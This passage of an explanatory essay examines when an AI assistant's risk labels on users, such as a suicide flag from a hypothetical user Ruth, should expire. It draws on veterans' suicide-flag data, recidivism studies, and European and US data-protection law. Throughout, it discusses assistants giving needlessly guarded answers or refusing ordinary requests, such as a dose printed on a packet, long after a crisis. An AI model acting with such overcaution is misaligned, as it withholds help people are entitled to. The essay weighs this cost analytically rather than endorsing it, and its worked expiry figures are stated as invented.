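The left side is the expected benefit of caution, and the right side is the expected loss from it. The two are equal when p = C / (B + C), so the label should expire when p falls to that threshold. If averting the harm is worth 99 times as much as sparing a safe user a guarded answer, the threshold is 1%. At 499 times as much, it is 0.2%.

B is smaller than the harm of an overdose, because a cautious answer prevents only some overdoses. Refusing to tell Ruth a dose she can read on the packet prevents very little harm. Asking how she has been might prevent more and would burden her less, so it would still be worthwhile at a much lower risk. One label may therefore need a different expiry date for each kind of caution it triggers.

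Suppose p is 5% on the day of the crisis, after allowing for the chance that the label is false. It then falls towards a floor of 0.1%, and the part above the floor halves every 30 days. After t days,

p = 0.1% + 4.9% × 2^(−t/30)

These numbers are invented. For Ruth, whose crisis was on 3 March, they give these expiry dates:

| Threshold | Value of B | Label expires after | Date for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
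| 1% | 99 times C | About 73 days | 15 May |
| 0.2% | 499 times C | About 168 days | 18 August |
| 0.1% | 999 times C | Never | None |

With either of the first two thresholds, Ruth would get an ordinary answer in September.

A mistake about the starting risk makes only a modest difference. If p began at 2.5%, the first two labels would each expire about a month sooner. The half-life matters more, because doubling it to 60 days would double both durations.

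The effect of the floor depends on the threshold. If the floor were 0.19% instead of 0.1%, the label with the 1% threshold would last only four days longer, but the one with the 0.2% threshold would last 267 days instead of 168. With a floor of 0.2%, the second label would never expire.

The label in the last row never expires because p approaches 0.1% without reaching it. Whether the company should keep the label depends on the risk when someone without one asks the same question. If that risk is also 0.1%, the company has as much reason to be careful with those people as with Ruth, so it can delete her note and use a request-level check for everybody. But if that risk is only 0.01%, Ruth's crisis has left a lasting difference, and the rule recommends a permanent label.

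The company also has to put values on B and C, and it may overvalue caution because families sue over deaths, as the Raines did, but hardly anyone will sue over a vague answer about back pain.

### Suicide flags on veterans' records

Researchers can test the shape of this curve with records from the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans. The VHA began flagging patients at high acute risk of suicide in 2008. A clinician refers the patient, and a suicide prevention coordinator decides whether to add the flag, which then appears whenever care staff open the patient's record. Staff are supposed to review each flag every 90 days and remove it once the acute danger has passed, but the VHA sets no deadline for removing it.

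*Suicide Mortality Among Veterans Health Administration Care Recipients With Suicide Risk Record Flags* covers 47,015 veterans who received a new flag between 2014 and 2016. The flags lasted 185 days on average, about two review periods, but this varied widely. The running total of suicides was 82 after 1 month, 119 after 2, 200 after 6, 265 after 9 and 316 after 12. Subtracting each total from the next gives the deaths in each period, and the published rates allow a similar calculation.

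| Time since the flag | Suicides | Suicides per month | Approximate yearly rate per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 82 | 82 | 2,058 |
| Month 2 | 37 | 37 | 960 |
| Months 3 to 6 | 81 | 20 | 530 |
| Months 7 to 9 | 65 | 22 | 570 |
| Months 10 to 12 | 51 | 17 | 430 |

Suicides fell by more than half in the second month, then settled at about 20 a month for the rest of the year. The rate for the whole year was 682 per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). After adjustment for age, sex and race, flagged veterans had 21 times the risk of veterans without a flag. Even so, more than 99% of the flagged veterans did not die by suicide that year.

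The veterans' risk fell faster at first than in the invented example. If 20 deaths a month is the floor, the deaths above it fell from about 62 in the first month to 17 in the second, a rate that halves the extra risk roughly every 16 days. But the veterans' floor is much higher, at about 15% of the starting risk compared with 2% in the example.

Suppose the chance of a dangerous request started at 5% and then followed the veterans' curve. It would fall below 1% after about 68 days, close to the 73 days in the example, but then level off at about 0.75%. With a 1% threshold, caution should therefore end after about ten weeks under either curve. With a 0.2% threshold, it would eventually end under the example's curve but never under the veterans' curve.

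This calculation uses only the shape of the veterans' curve, and that shape may differ for users of a chat assistant. About 40% of the veterans had a documented suicide attempt in the 30 days before the flag, and a similar share had entered a psychiatric ward. A coordinator had also reviewed each veteran's case, whereas a classifier flagged Ruth's single message. Deaths are also an imperfect guide to dangerous requests, since many suicidal people don't ask an assistant about suicide.

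Other evidence suggests that the danger is greatest early on. The medical news site MDedge reports that suicide risk peaks after people leave psychiatric units, with 40% of suicidal behaviours occurring within 90 days.

### What the extra care hides

The flag brings veterans extra care, which makes the curve harder to interpret. The coordinator asks their doctors to check the treatment plan in light of the risk, and staff keep monitoring them for suicidal thoughts. If this care saves lives, the risk without it would be higher than the table suggests and might last longer. Some of the steep fall after the first month could be due to this care. In that case, a hospital that removed every flag after ten weeks might see deaths rise again.

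The researchers say that separating the effect of the flag from the natural course of a crisis would require comparing flagged patients with similar patients who have no flag. They instead compared flagged patients with veterans in general, most of whom had not recently been in crisis.

In the year after staff removed a flag, the suicide rate was 408 per 100,000 person-years. This is well below 682, but it doesn't show that removal is harmless, because staff are supposed to remove flags from patients who have improved. These patients' risk was still about 12 times that of veterans without a flag, though some may have a long-term risk that another few months with a flag would not have changed.

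The rate was 600 in the first month after removal and fell to about 400 over the following months. The researchers could not tell whether some patients had lost support they still needed or staff had removed a few flags before the crisis was over. Either would be a reason to withdraw support gradually.

VHA has since moved in that direction. A 2020 notice requires coordinators to keep contacting veterans every month for a year after removing the flag. Friendly messages burden a recovered patient very little, so under the expiry rule they can continue long after closer supervision has ended.

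The most reasonable reading of these data is that an assistant should use strong caution for some weeks and light caution for longer. Strong caution might mean asking Ruth directly about suicide and withholding details that could help her plan an overdose. Light caution might mean asking how she has been since the spring, then answering normally if nothing she says is worrying. The veterans' curve doesn't show when to end the light caution, because the last three months of the year look much like the months before them.

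### A flag removed without a conversation

*Alleged Deficiencies in Mental Health Care Prior to a Death by Suicide* (2019), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), describes a flag that ended too casually. Staff at the VA hospital system in San Diego added the flag in summer 2017, after a patient in their twenties disclosed a suicide attempt, and renewed it twice.

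In late winter 2018 the patient told a suicide prevention coordinator by phone that the depression had eased and the suicidal thoughts were less frequent. The coordinator called again about 30 and 45 days later but could not reach the patient. In spring, more than two months after their last conversation, the coordinator asked to have the flag removed without consulting the treatment team. The coordinator wrote in the request that primary care and psychiatry were following the patient, but the last primary care appointment had been a year earlier, and the patient had no future appointments with either.

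That summer the patient came to the emergency department with thoughts of suicide. Staff kept the patient under constant observation, and a psychiatry resident offered admission, which the patient declined. The patient went home after about five hours, did not return for the planned follow-up, and died by suicide within about two weeks.

The inspectors thought that if staff had reached the patient in spring, the patient might have returned to treatment, and staff might have kept the flag and monitored more closely. VA replied that the emergency department had provided adequate care and that its review found no contributing factor in the death. The emergency staff recognised the danger without an active flag, so having one would probably have added little that night. The loss of regular calls and reviews in the months before more plausibly did harm, though nobody can know whether they would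 have prevented the death.

At the time, VHA told staff to remove a flag promptly once the high risk had passed, but gave no criteria for deciding when it had. The 2020 notice calls for documented evidence that the risk has fallen, a discussion with the patient's clinicians and a completed safety plan.

AI companies could easily repeat the coordinator's mistake. If a system made Ruth's label expire sooner because she had sent nothing alarming since March, it would be treating her silence as recovery. A company that let the label expire on a fixed date would know no more about how she was, but it would at least not have recorded that she was well.

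Even when there are criteria for removing a label, staff may not follow the required procedures. VA OIG's *Review of Care Provided to a Patient Who Died by Suicide* (2026) describes a patient in Marion, Illinois, whose record staff flagged in 2022. They removed the flag in early 2023 and restored it that summer, after the patient reported suicidal thoughts and a plan. They removed it again in early 2024, and the patient died that spring. The inspectors found that staff had not told the patient about changes to the flag or entered the required note about its removal. They also found serious failures in the patient's physical care after repeated head injuries, so the handling of the flag may have had little to do with the death.

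The Marion patient's history also shows a weakness in the expiry formula, which assumes that risk declines smoothly after a single crisis. If a second crisis occurs, the expiry period has to restart. A company could also reasonably make the second label last longer, since someone who has relapsed once may well relapse again.

### Violent behaviour and old arrests

VHA reviews its flags for violent or disruptive behaviour much less often than its suicide flags, which should have eight reviews in two years. VA's *Patient Record Flags (PRF) User Guide* (2019) reproduces a 2010 directive that requires a review of behavioural flags at least every two years. An earlier review may be appropriate if the patient's risk changes significantly or the patient asks for one.

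The longer interval would make sense if a risk of violence faded more slowly than a suicidal crisis. Research on criminal records gives this idea some support, but it measures arrests, which depend partly on where police look.

In *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism*, Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway (2006) used police records on 13,160 males born in 1958 who grew up in Philadelphia to test whether people with an old arrest eventually become no more likely to offend than people without one. After five years, the difference between the groups was small but still statistically significant, and it kept shrinking. The researchers urged policymakers to consider dropping the label "offender" after enough time without a new offence. A summary of the work, the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Megan Kurlychek*, says the two groups become similar, but not identical, after six to seven years.

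*Enduring risk?* (2007) studied people born in Racine, Wisconsin, in 1942 and found little or no distinguishable difference between those with an old record and those with none. A gap as small as the one in Philadelphia is easy to miss, so the two results may not conflict.

Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, used a larger set of records, covering more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest in New York State was in 1980. They focused on people who were 16, 18 or 20 at the time. For each group, they calculated how many years without another arrest it took for the risk of arrest to fall to the average for people of the same age.

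| First arrest | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Burglary | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

This is a lenient comparison, because the average includes people who were arrested recently. When the 18-year-olds arrested for robbery reached that average, their chance of another arrest was still almost 10% a year.

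Blumstein and Nakamura also compared people who had an old arrest with people who had never been arrested. The first group's risk came very close to the second's but was still slightly higher even after 20 years. An employer who insisted on equal risk would therefore never disregard the record, just as the label with the 0.1% threshold never expired. To set a time limit, the employer has to decide how large a difference in risk to accept.

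With an allowance of five percentage points, people first arrested at 18 met the standard after 4.8 years for property crimes and 8.0 years for violent ones. That allowance is generous, because people with no earlier arrest had less than a 3% chance of arrest a year. Someone just inside the limit could be more than two and a half times as likely to be arrested as they were. An employer who wanted a smaller allowance would have to wait longer.

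*Statement of Shawn D. Bushway* notes, "Non-offenders do not have zero risk." *Redeemed Compared to Whom?* (2017) argues that employers give too much weight to the time since the last offence, and that some of their standards are too strict even for many workers without records. It proposes using the risk employers already accept from those workers as a benchmark.

An AI company could use the same kind of benchmark for Ruth. Suppose a man with no label says he has just lost his job and his marriage, then asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller. If the company's AI would answer him normally, the company needs a good reason to treat Ruth's question about her back more cautiously six months after her crisis.

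A company can't use the years in the table as durations for a violence label. Someone who tells an assistant that he would like to kill his former boss may never have hurt anyone, while everyone in the New York data had been arrested. The estimates are also probably too low, because Blumstein and Nakamura could not see arrests in other states. The most useful lesson for a company is to measure how the risk falls over time among its own users and to choose openly how much extra risk it will accept.

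Without such measurements, people tend to pick round numbers. The National Institute of Justice's *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009) gives five and ten years as typical cut-offs that employers choose arbitrarily. Blumstein and Nakamura suggest that seven years may be common because five seems too short and ten too long. The one-year limit researchers have proposed for hospital flags has no firmer basis.

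### Estimating the risk when someone reads the label

A system can gradually give a label less weight instead of dropping it all at once on a set date. *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues, 2022) proposes the "reset principle", under which a background check should estimate someone's risk on the day of the check. Existing methods usually estimate it as of the last conviction or release from prison, which may have been many years earlier.

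They tested the idea on conviction records for more than a million people in North Carolina. Most people with a conviction never had another. After enough time without a new conviction, even people who started in the highest-risk group resembled those who started in the lowest.

In Ruth's case, the company would store what happened and the date, 3 March, and the system would work out in September how much the event still mattered. This would prevent the mistake of turning "was suicidal on 3 March" into "is suicidal". It would also make the caution fade gradually, whereas a fixed expiry date would abruptly change the answers she gets.

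The estimate's weakness is that it needs a reliable record of what happened next. Courts record new convictions, so ten years without one is good evidence that someone has changed, even though some crimes go undetected. An AI company seldom learns whether a user has another crisis, particularly if she stops using the assistant. The company could still make the label fade on a fixed schedule, but it should not assume that the schedule suits that user.

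### Automatic expiry or periodic review?

If nobody acts, a label under periodic review usually continues, while a label with automatic expiry ends. This difference matters because people often don't act. In the veterans' data, staff took no recorded action on 41.3% of new flags within 100 days, although each was due for review after 90. Some of those reviews may have been only slightly late, but the flags remained until they happened.

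Within the same 100 days, staff renewed 53.6% of the flags and removed 4.2%, so they kept about 93% of the flags they made a decision on. They may well have been right, since the suicide rate was still high in the following months. But a reviewer also has a personal reason to renew. Inspectors may investigate a removal if the patient later dies, as they did in San Diego, while nobody is likely to investigate a flag that stayed on for an extra six months.

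Regular reviews are possible when there aren't too many labels. In a separate inspection of how facilities manage violence, VA OIG found that most clinicians had reviewed older behavioural flags as required. WorldVistA also documents a helpful setting in VHA's software that notifies staff 60 days before a behavioural flag is due for review. According to *Managing Risk and Care*, VHA had roughly 20,000 active flags of all kinds in November 2025. VA officials said they had no central data on how often staff remove flags, so it is hard to tell whether the reviews change much.

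A service of ChatGPT's size could produce millions of risk labels a week, so most would have to expire automatically. Reviewers could then concentrate on a few serious cases, such as a credible threat against a named person.

Some people will still be in danger when their label expires. Someone planning an attack could wait for the label to expire, though they could also open a second account straight away, as Van Rootselaar did. For people in a suicidal crisis, losing the label would be serious if it were the assistant's only protection, but the assistant can still respond to what they say in the current conversation, and a new sign of danger can create a new label. Early expiry therefore does less harm with an assistant than at a hospital that also stops its phone calls when the label expires.

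New evidence should be able to extend a label if the evidence doesn't depend on that label. If Ruth said in June that she was thinking about suicide again, that should restart the label's time limit, but her question about back pain should not.

Keeping a label for a long time also has a drawback that the expiry rule easily leaves out. The 2010 VHA directive warns that flags work because they are unusual enough to catch a reader's attention, so inappropriate use of any flag weakens all of them. The researchers who studied veterans' suicides also worried that keeping flags for longer could lead to alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore warnings. Alert fatigue may not affect a model, but Ruth could tire of the questions her note prompts. By the tenth time the assistant asks how she is, she may say whatever gets her an answer. The caution then burdens her more and prevents less harm,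 which is a reason to end it even if her risk has stopped falling.

A company could end strong caution automatically after about ten weeks and light caution after no more than a year. The ten-week limit assumes a threshold of 1% and would change if the company valued B and C differently. The one-year limit is also a judgement, partly because the veterans' study followed people for only 12 months. To keep a label longer in a serious case, a reviewer would have to renew it and record why. Ruth's strong caution would then have ended in mid-May. In September, the assistant would have asked how she had been and, if her reply gave no cause for concern, told her the maximum dose.

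## What does the law say about keeping and correcting such labels?

No law sets a fixed time limit for keeping a label like Ruth's. In Europe, the company would have to justify how long it keeps the label, and Ruth could ask to see it, have it corrected and, in some cases, have it erased. The United States sets fixed time limits and dispute deadlines for credit reports, but these rules probably don't apply to an AI company's own notes.

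Suppose Ruth lives in Dublin. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU, including American companies. It covers all information about an identifiable person, so it covers a safety summary, a risk score or a ticked box on her account. Courts have apparently not yet ruled on a chat assistant's risk labels. The closest guidance comes from cases about credit scores, exam scripts and taxi drivers.

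### Writing the note in March

A company needs a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR for every use of personal data. It could rely on its "legitimate interests" to remember that Ruth writes in Python, provided her interests don't outweigh its own. A note about suicidal thoughts must also satisfy Article 9, which prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies.

The note very likely counts as health data, even though Ruth never mentioned a diagnosis and the software only inferred that she was suicidal. In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in case C-184/20 that information which reveals something sensitive indirectly, through comparison or deduction, gets the same protection as information that states it openly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests.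 An ethics commission published the declarations online, and some named a spouse or partner, which let readers work out the declarant's sexual orientation.

The ruling concerned sexual orientation, but the judges supported it with the GDPR's definition of health data, which includes a person's past, current or future mental health. Ruth's label would therefore remain health data in September even if she had recovered in April.

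A false label gets the same protection, so a company can't avoid Article 9 by pointing out that its classifier is often wrong. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct. In the *Lindenapotheke* case (2024), it ruled that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even though the customer may be buying the medicine for someone else.

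Few of the exceptions fit. One allows the use of health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and Ruth was able to type. Another covers medical care by professionals with a duty of secrecy, which a chat assistant doesn't have. The most plausible exception is explicit consent. The company would have to tell Ruth about this particular use of her health data and get her agreement to it. She could withdraw her consent at any time, including on 4 March, when the label is most likely to be accurate and useful.

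A government could solve this problem by passing a law that permits such notes under another exception, for "substantial public interest". Britain, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has a similar law. Its Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use health data without consent to protect an adult at risk of harm, for example when asking for consent would undermine the protection. But the adult must have needs for care and support that leave them unable to protect themselves. Ruth might meet that condition on 3 March, but probably not in September if she has recovered.

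Without such a law, a company may offer less protection in Europe. Facebook left the EU out in 2017 when it introduced software that scanned posts for signs of suicide, and news reports at the time attributed the exclusion to European privacy law.

Article 9 may not apply to the man who told his assistant he would like to kill his former boss, because a threat doesn't necessarily reveal anything about his health. The company could then rely on legitimate interests, including the boss's safety, and the man couldn't get the label removed by withdrawing consent. European law may therefore make it easier to keep a label about danger to others than one about danger to the user.

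### How long the company may keep it

Article 5 contains the rules that matter most when a company keeps a label for months. The company must keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose, and the company may keep them in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires.

Ruth's label is presumably meant to protect her during and after a crisis. The company must be able to show that it follows these rules, so it can't choose a one-year limit just because it sounds careful. It would need evidence about how long the danger lasts, such as the veterans' suicide figures or, better, a study of its own users. The GDPR's preamble says that companies should set time limits for erasing data or reviewing it periodically.

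The GDPR also counts storing data as using it, so a company that stops showing Ruth's label to the model after ten weeks must then delete the label or have another lawful purpose for keeping it. Anthropic would likewise have to justify keeping classification scores for up to seven years, which might be easier for repeated attempts to build a weapon than for a single mistaken flag.

The data must also be "adequate", which means a company can store too little as well as too much. A tick beside "self-harm" with no other detail might not be adequate.

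The CJEU has applied these principles to a label that was kept after it had served its purpose. When a German court releases someone from their remaining debts after insolvency, the public register shows this for six months, but credit agencies kept it on file for three years, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies*. The court's press release, CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes this longer retention as contrary to the GDPR. The release from debt is meant to give people a fresh start, and the agencies' records prolonged the damage to their credit.

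German lawmakers had already set a limit of six months, so the judges could compare the agencies' three years with it. No lawmaker has set a limit for suicide labels, so a court would find it much harder to say that twelve months is too long in Ruth's case and ten weeks is not.

### People whom no court has convicted

The best-known European ruling against indefinite records is *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), from the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the CJEU. Police in England arrested S., an 11-year-old boy, on suspicion of attempted robbery, and a court acquitted him. Police also arrested Michael Marper on suspicion of harassing his partner, but prosecutors dropped the case after the couple reconciled. The police kept both people's fingerprints, DNA profiles and cell samples, which the law allowed them to hold indefinitely.

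The judges unanimously found a violation of the right to private life. They accepted that the DNA database had helped to solve and prevent crimes, but objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" power to keep people's data, which applied regardless of the suspect's age or the seriousness of the suspected offence. The police could keep the data indefinitely, acquitted people had few ways to have it removed, and there was no independent review of whether keeping it was still justified. The court was also concerned about stigma, because the police treated people entitled to the presumption of innocence in the same way as convicted criminals.

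A permanent risk label could have all of these faults. It could be the same for a song lyric as for a suicide plan, and for a 14-year-old as for an adult, and it might never be reviewed. Permanent retention is harder to defend for Ruth than for S, because a DNA profile can link someone to a crime decades later, while Ruth's label becomes less useful over time.

The human rights convention binds governments, so Ruth couldn't use this ruling to sue an AI company directly. The ruling would matter more if the company referred a user to the police and they kept a record after finding no threat. Britain changed its DNA rules in 2012. Police in England and Wales can now usually keep a DNA profile for three years if the person was charged with a serious offence but not convicted, and a court can extend that by two years.

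### Can a judgement about risk be inaccurate?

Suppose Ruth was quoting a song on 3 March and the label reads "judged at risk of suicide". The company could argue that the label is accurate, because its classifier did make that judgement.

The CJEU considered a similar problem in *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, and that their accuracy depended on why the examiners had collected them. The script exists to show what the candidate knew, so a wrong answer is not inaccurate data, but a comment would be inaccurate if it failed to record the examiner's real opinion.

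This test helps Ruth. An examiner's comment records a past assessment, but a company keeps a risk label so that a system can decide how to treat her now. Ruth was quoting a song, so if the label leads the system to treat her as someone who was suicidal, it is inaccurate for its purpose, even though the classifier did flag her.

European data protection authorities took a more cautious view in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. In one example, a doctor's computer places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The authorities wrote that this profile isn't necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never gets the disease, because it only describes a probability. The patient can still add their own statement.

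Under this approach, the wording of the label is crucial. With the invented classifier that was right about 19% of the people it flagged, "about a one in five chance of being at risk" would be accurate on 3 March, and "suicidal" would usually be false. By September, each wording gives Ruth a different argument:

| Wording of the label | Accurate in September? | Ruth's best argument |
|---|---|---|
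| "Ruth is suicidal" | No, if she has recovered or was never suicidal | The company must correct it |
| "On 3 March Ruth said she wanted to die" | Yes, but misleading if she was quoting a song | The company must add the missing context |
| "The classifier flagged Ruth for suicide risk on 3 March" | Yes, even if the classifier was wrong | The company no longer needs it and must erase it |

A record can be corrected without being deleted. Britain's data protection regulator accepts that a medical record may keep a disproved diagnosis, because it explains the treatment the patient received. An AI company could make a similar case for keeping a short entry saying that a reviewer checked Ruth's flag and found a song. It would have a much weaker case for continuing to show the model the original warning.

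### Ruth's rights in September

Article 15 gives Ruth the right to a copy of her personal data, which would include the label. The company must also tell her why it uses the data, who has received them, and how long it plans to keep them or how it will decide when to delete them. If she asks on 10 September, it has until 10 October to respond, or until 10 December if the request is complex.

The company can withhold details, including some trade secrets, if disclosing them would harm other people's rights. It can also refuse requests that are clearly unfounded or excessive. Irish law adds an exception for health data that would be likely to seriously harm the person's physical or mental health if they saw it. A company without medical staff must consult a health practitioner before using this exception. A company might try to use it to withhold a note that quotes Ruth's own message, though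 such a note would rarely be harmful enough to qualify.

Once Ruth has seen the label, Article 16 lets her demand that the company correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data. Article 18 may help sooner, because if she disputes the label's accuracy, she can require the company to stop using it while it checks. This right has exceptions, including one to protect other people's rights, so the company could keep using the label on the man who threatened his boss even while he disputes it. That exception wouldn't apply to Ruth's label, which is there to protect only her.

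Article 17 gives her the right to have the label erased if the company no longer needs it, never had a lawful ground for it, or relied on her consent and she withdraws it. The company can refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or it needs the data for a legal claim.

The right to object, in Article 21, applies when the company relies on legitimate interests instead of consent. Ruth would explain her situation, and the company would have to stop unless it could show "compelling legitimate grounds" that override her interests. For the man who threatened his boss, protecting the boss's life is an obvious ground, at least for some months. For Ruth, the company would have to argue that her own safety outweighs her wishes. That argument is reasonable while she is in crisis, but much less so six months later, when her problem is a bad back.

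### Is a guarded answer an automated decision?

Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have a legal effect on someone or "similarly significantly" affect them. The leading case began when a bank refused a German woman a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. The CJEU (2023) held that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that the agency only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions.

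The judgment sets three conditions. Ruth's case would easily meet the first two, because the court reads "decision" broadly and software both writes the label and acts on it. The third is difficult because a more cautious answer may not affect her significantly enough.

For a single question about painkillers, it probably doesn't. She can read the packet, and a question about how she has been takes her a few seconds to answer. The criteria in the 2018 guidelines are whether a decision changes people's circumstances, behaviour or choices, lasts a long time, or excludes them from something. Most of the examples concern loans, jobs, education and health care.

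The case is stronger if she gets worse answers to health questions for months without knowing why. The same guidelines recognise that something with little effect on most people can significantly affect vulnerable adults. A more recent ruling also suggests that the stakes needn't be large. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). The CJEU applied the rules on automated decisions, but the main dispute was about what the customer could learn, and a refused contract is a clearer event than a vague answer.

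Losing an account is the clearest example. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in which Uber deactivated four drivers after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. A programmer who lost her main tool for a week because of an automatic cyber flag could make a similar argument, but someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes would struggle to.

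If Article 22 applies, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it. A company can normally make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. For health data, contractual necessity is not enough, so the company again needs Ruth's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If it relies on her consent, it must at least let her reach a human, express her point of view and contest the decision.

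She could also demand an explanation. In the Austrian case, CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the court held that people can require a company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

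The court suggested that a company could describe how different personal data would have changed the result. An AI company can do this unusually well, because it can rerun Ruth's question without the label and show her both answers. The judgment doesn't require the company to fully explain why a language model chose particular words, which nobody can do.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. None of them is law yet. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), which should happen in February (Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*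 (2026)). Parliament approved changes to a different law, the AI Act, in June 2026 (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)).

The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), leaves the articles on Ruth's rights of access, correction, erasure and objection unchanged. But both the Commission and the Council want to change a general rule in Article 12 about when companies can refuse requests. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could refuse an access request from someone who abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Turki gives the example of a worker who wants evidence for an employment dispute. A parent who requested a dead teenager's flags for a lawsuit might face the same objection, if national law allowed the request at all. The Council draft drops the wording about purposes other than data protection and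 would instead require the company to demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention.

The draft would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in an AI system by accident. The exception is aimed mainly at training data, and the draft's preamble says it does not cover sensitive data that people give to a system already in use, so Article 9 would still protect Ruth's message on 3 March.

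The Commission wanted to restructure Article 22. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the idea. But the June draft amends the article to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Turki reports that this would have put Uber in a stronger position against its drivers. The change would make less difference to Ruth, because the current rules don't let companies use the contract route for health data, but it could matter a great deal to people with cyber or violence flags.

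### Credit reports in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but since 1970 it has had a detailed law about one kind of label. The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates companies such as Equifax, which collect information about people and sell reports to lenders, insurers and employers. Its rules would transfer to risk labels quite easily:

| Rule for credit reports | Equivalent for Ruth's label |
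|---|---|
| A lender who turns someone down because of a report must tell them and name the agency | The assistant tells her that an old note affected its answer |
| Agencies must drop most negative items after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten | The label has a fixed final date |
| An agency must investigate a dispute within 30 days, or 45 if the person sends more information | The company checks the label within a set time |
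| The agency must correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify | The company deletes the label if it no longer has the conversation |
| The agency can restore a deleted item only if its source certifies that it is accurate, and must notify the person | A removed label can't quietly return |

The fourth rule would make the biggest difference. If a company had already deleted the conversation behind a classification score, it couldn't keep the score once someone disputed it. The company would have to delete the score or keep the evidence for as long as it kept the score. The fifth rule addresses removed labels coming back, as some penicillin labels did.

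Seven years, the limit Congress chose for debts, would be far too long for Ruth. Criminal convictions have no time limit, and the limits don't apply to reports for jobs paying $75,000 or more. The useful part of the rule is that an item disappears without the person having to ask. In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, about one in five people had a credit report error that an agency corrected after they disputed it.

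The Act probably doesn't cover an assistant's own labels. It applies to businesses that assemble information about people to supply reports to others, for decisions about matters such as credit, insurance and employment. OpenAI writes safety summaries for its own model to use in conversation. Even if it sold them to an employer, it could claim an exemption for reports that contain only a company's own experience with its customer. The Act would be much more likely to cover a firm that pooled flags from several AI companies and sold the combined file for checks on job applicants.

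### California and Washington

If Ruth lived in California, she would have some of the rights she has in Dublin. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people see and correct the information large businesses hold about them. It also prohibits a business from keeping personal information longer than reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. If a business refuses to correct health information, the person can add a statement of up to 250 words about each disputed item.

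The right to deletion is narrower, because it covers only information a business collected from the person. Ruth's message qualifies, but the company could argue that the label doesn't, since its own software produced it. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people have a right to see such inferences, but that doesn't settle whether they can have them deleted. The company could also invoke exceptions for security or for complying with another law.

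California's rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated technology for a "significant decision" have until 1 January 2027 to meet the main requirements. They must tell people beforehand, explain how the technology reached its result, and usually offer a way to opt out or appeal to a human.

The list of significant decisions covers financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. A guarded answer about painkillers probably doesn't count as one. Ruth could argue that an assistant which advises her on medicines provides a health care service, but AI companies generally tell users that their products don't replace a doctor. The California rules apply only to the listed fields, which makes them more predictable for companies but less useful to Ruth. By contrast, courts can extend Article 22's "similarly significant"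 test to new situations.

A separate rule that may matter more requires businesses that process sensitive personal information, including health information, to assess the risks to people's privacy. They have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026 and is still going on. In the assessment, a company would at least have to write down why it needs suicide labels and how long it keeps them.

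Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 is closer to Article 9. It explicitly covers health information that a company infers from other data with an algorithm. A company generally needs consent to collect such information, unless collecting it is necessary for a service the person requested. People can also demand that the company delete it. A company would probably argue that safety is part of the service, but Ruth could reply that she requested only a dose in September.

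### Duties to respond to self-harm

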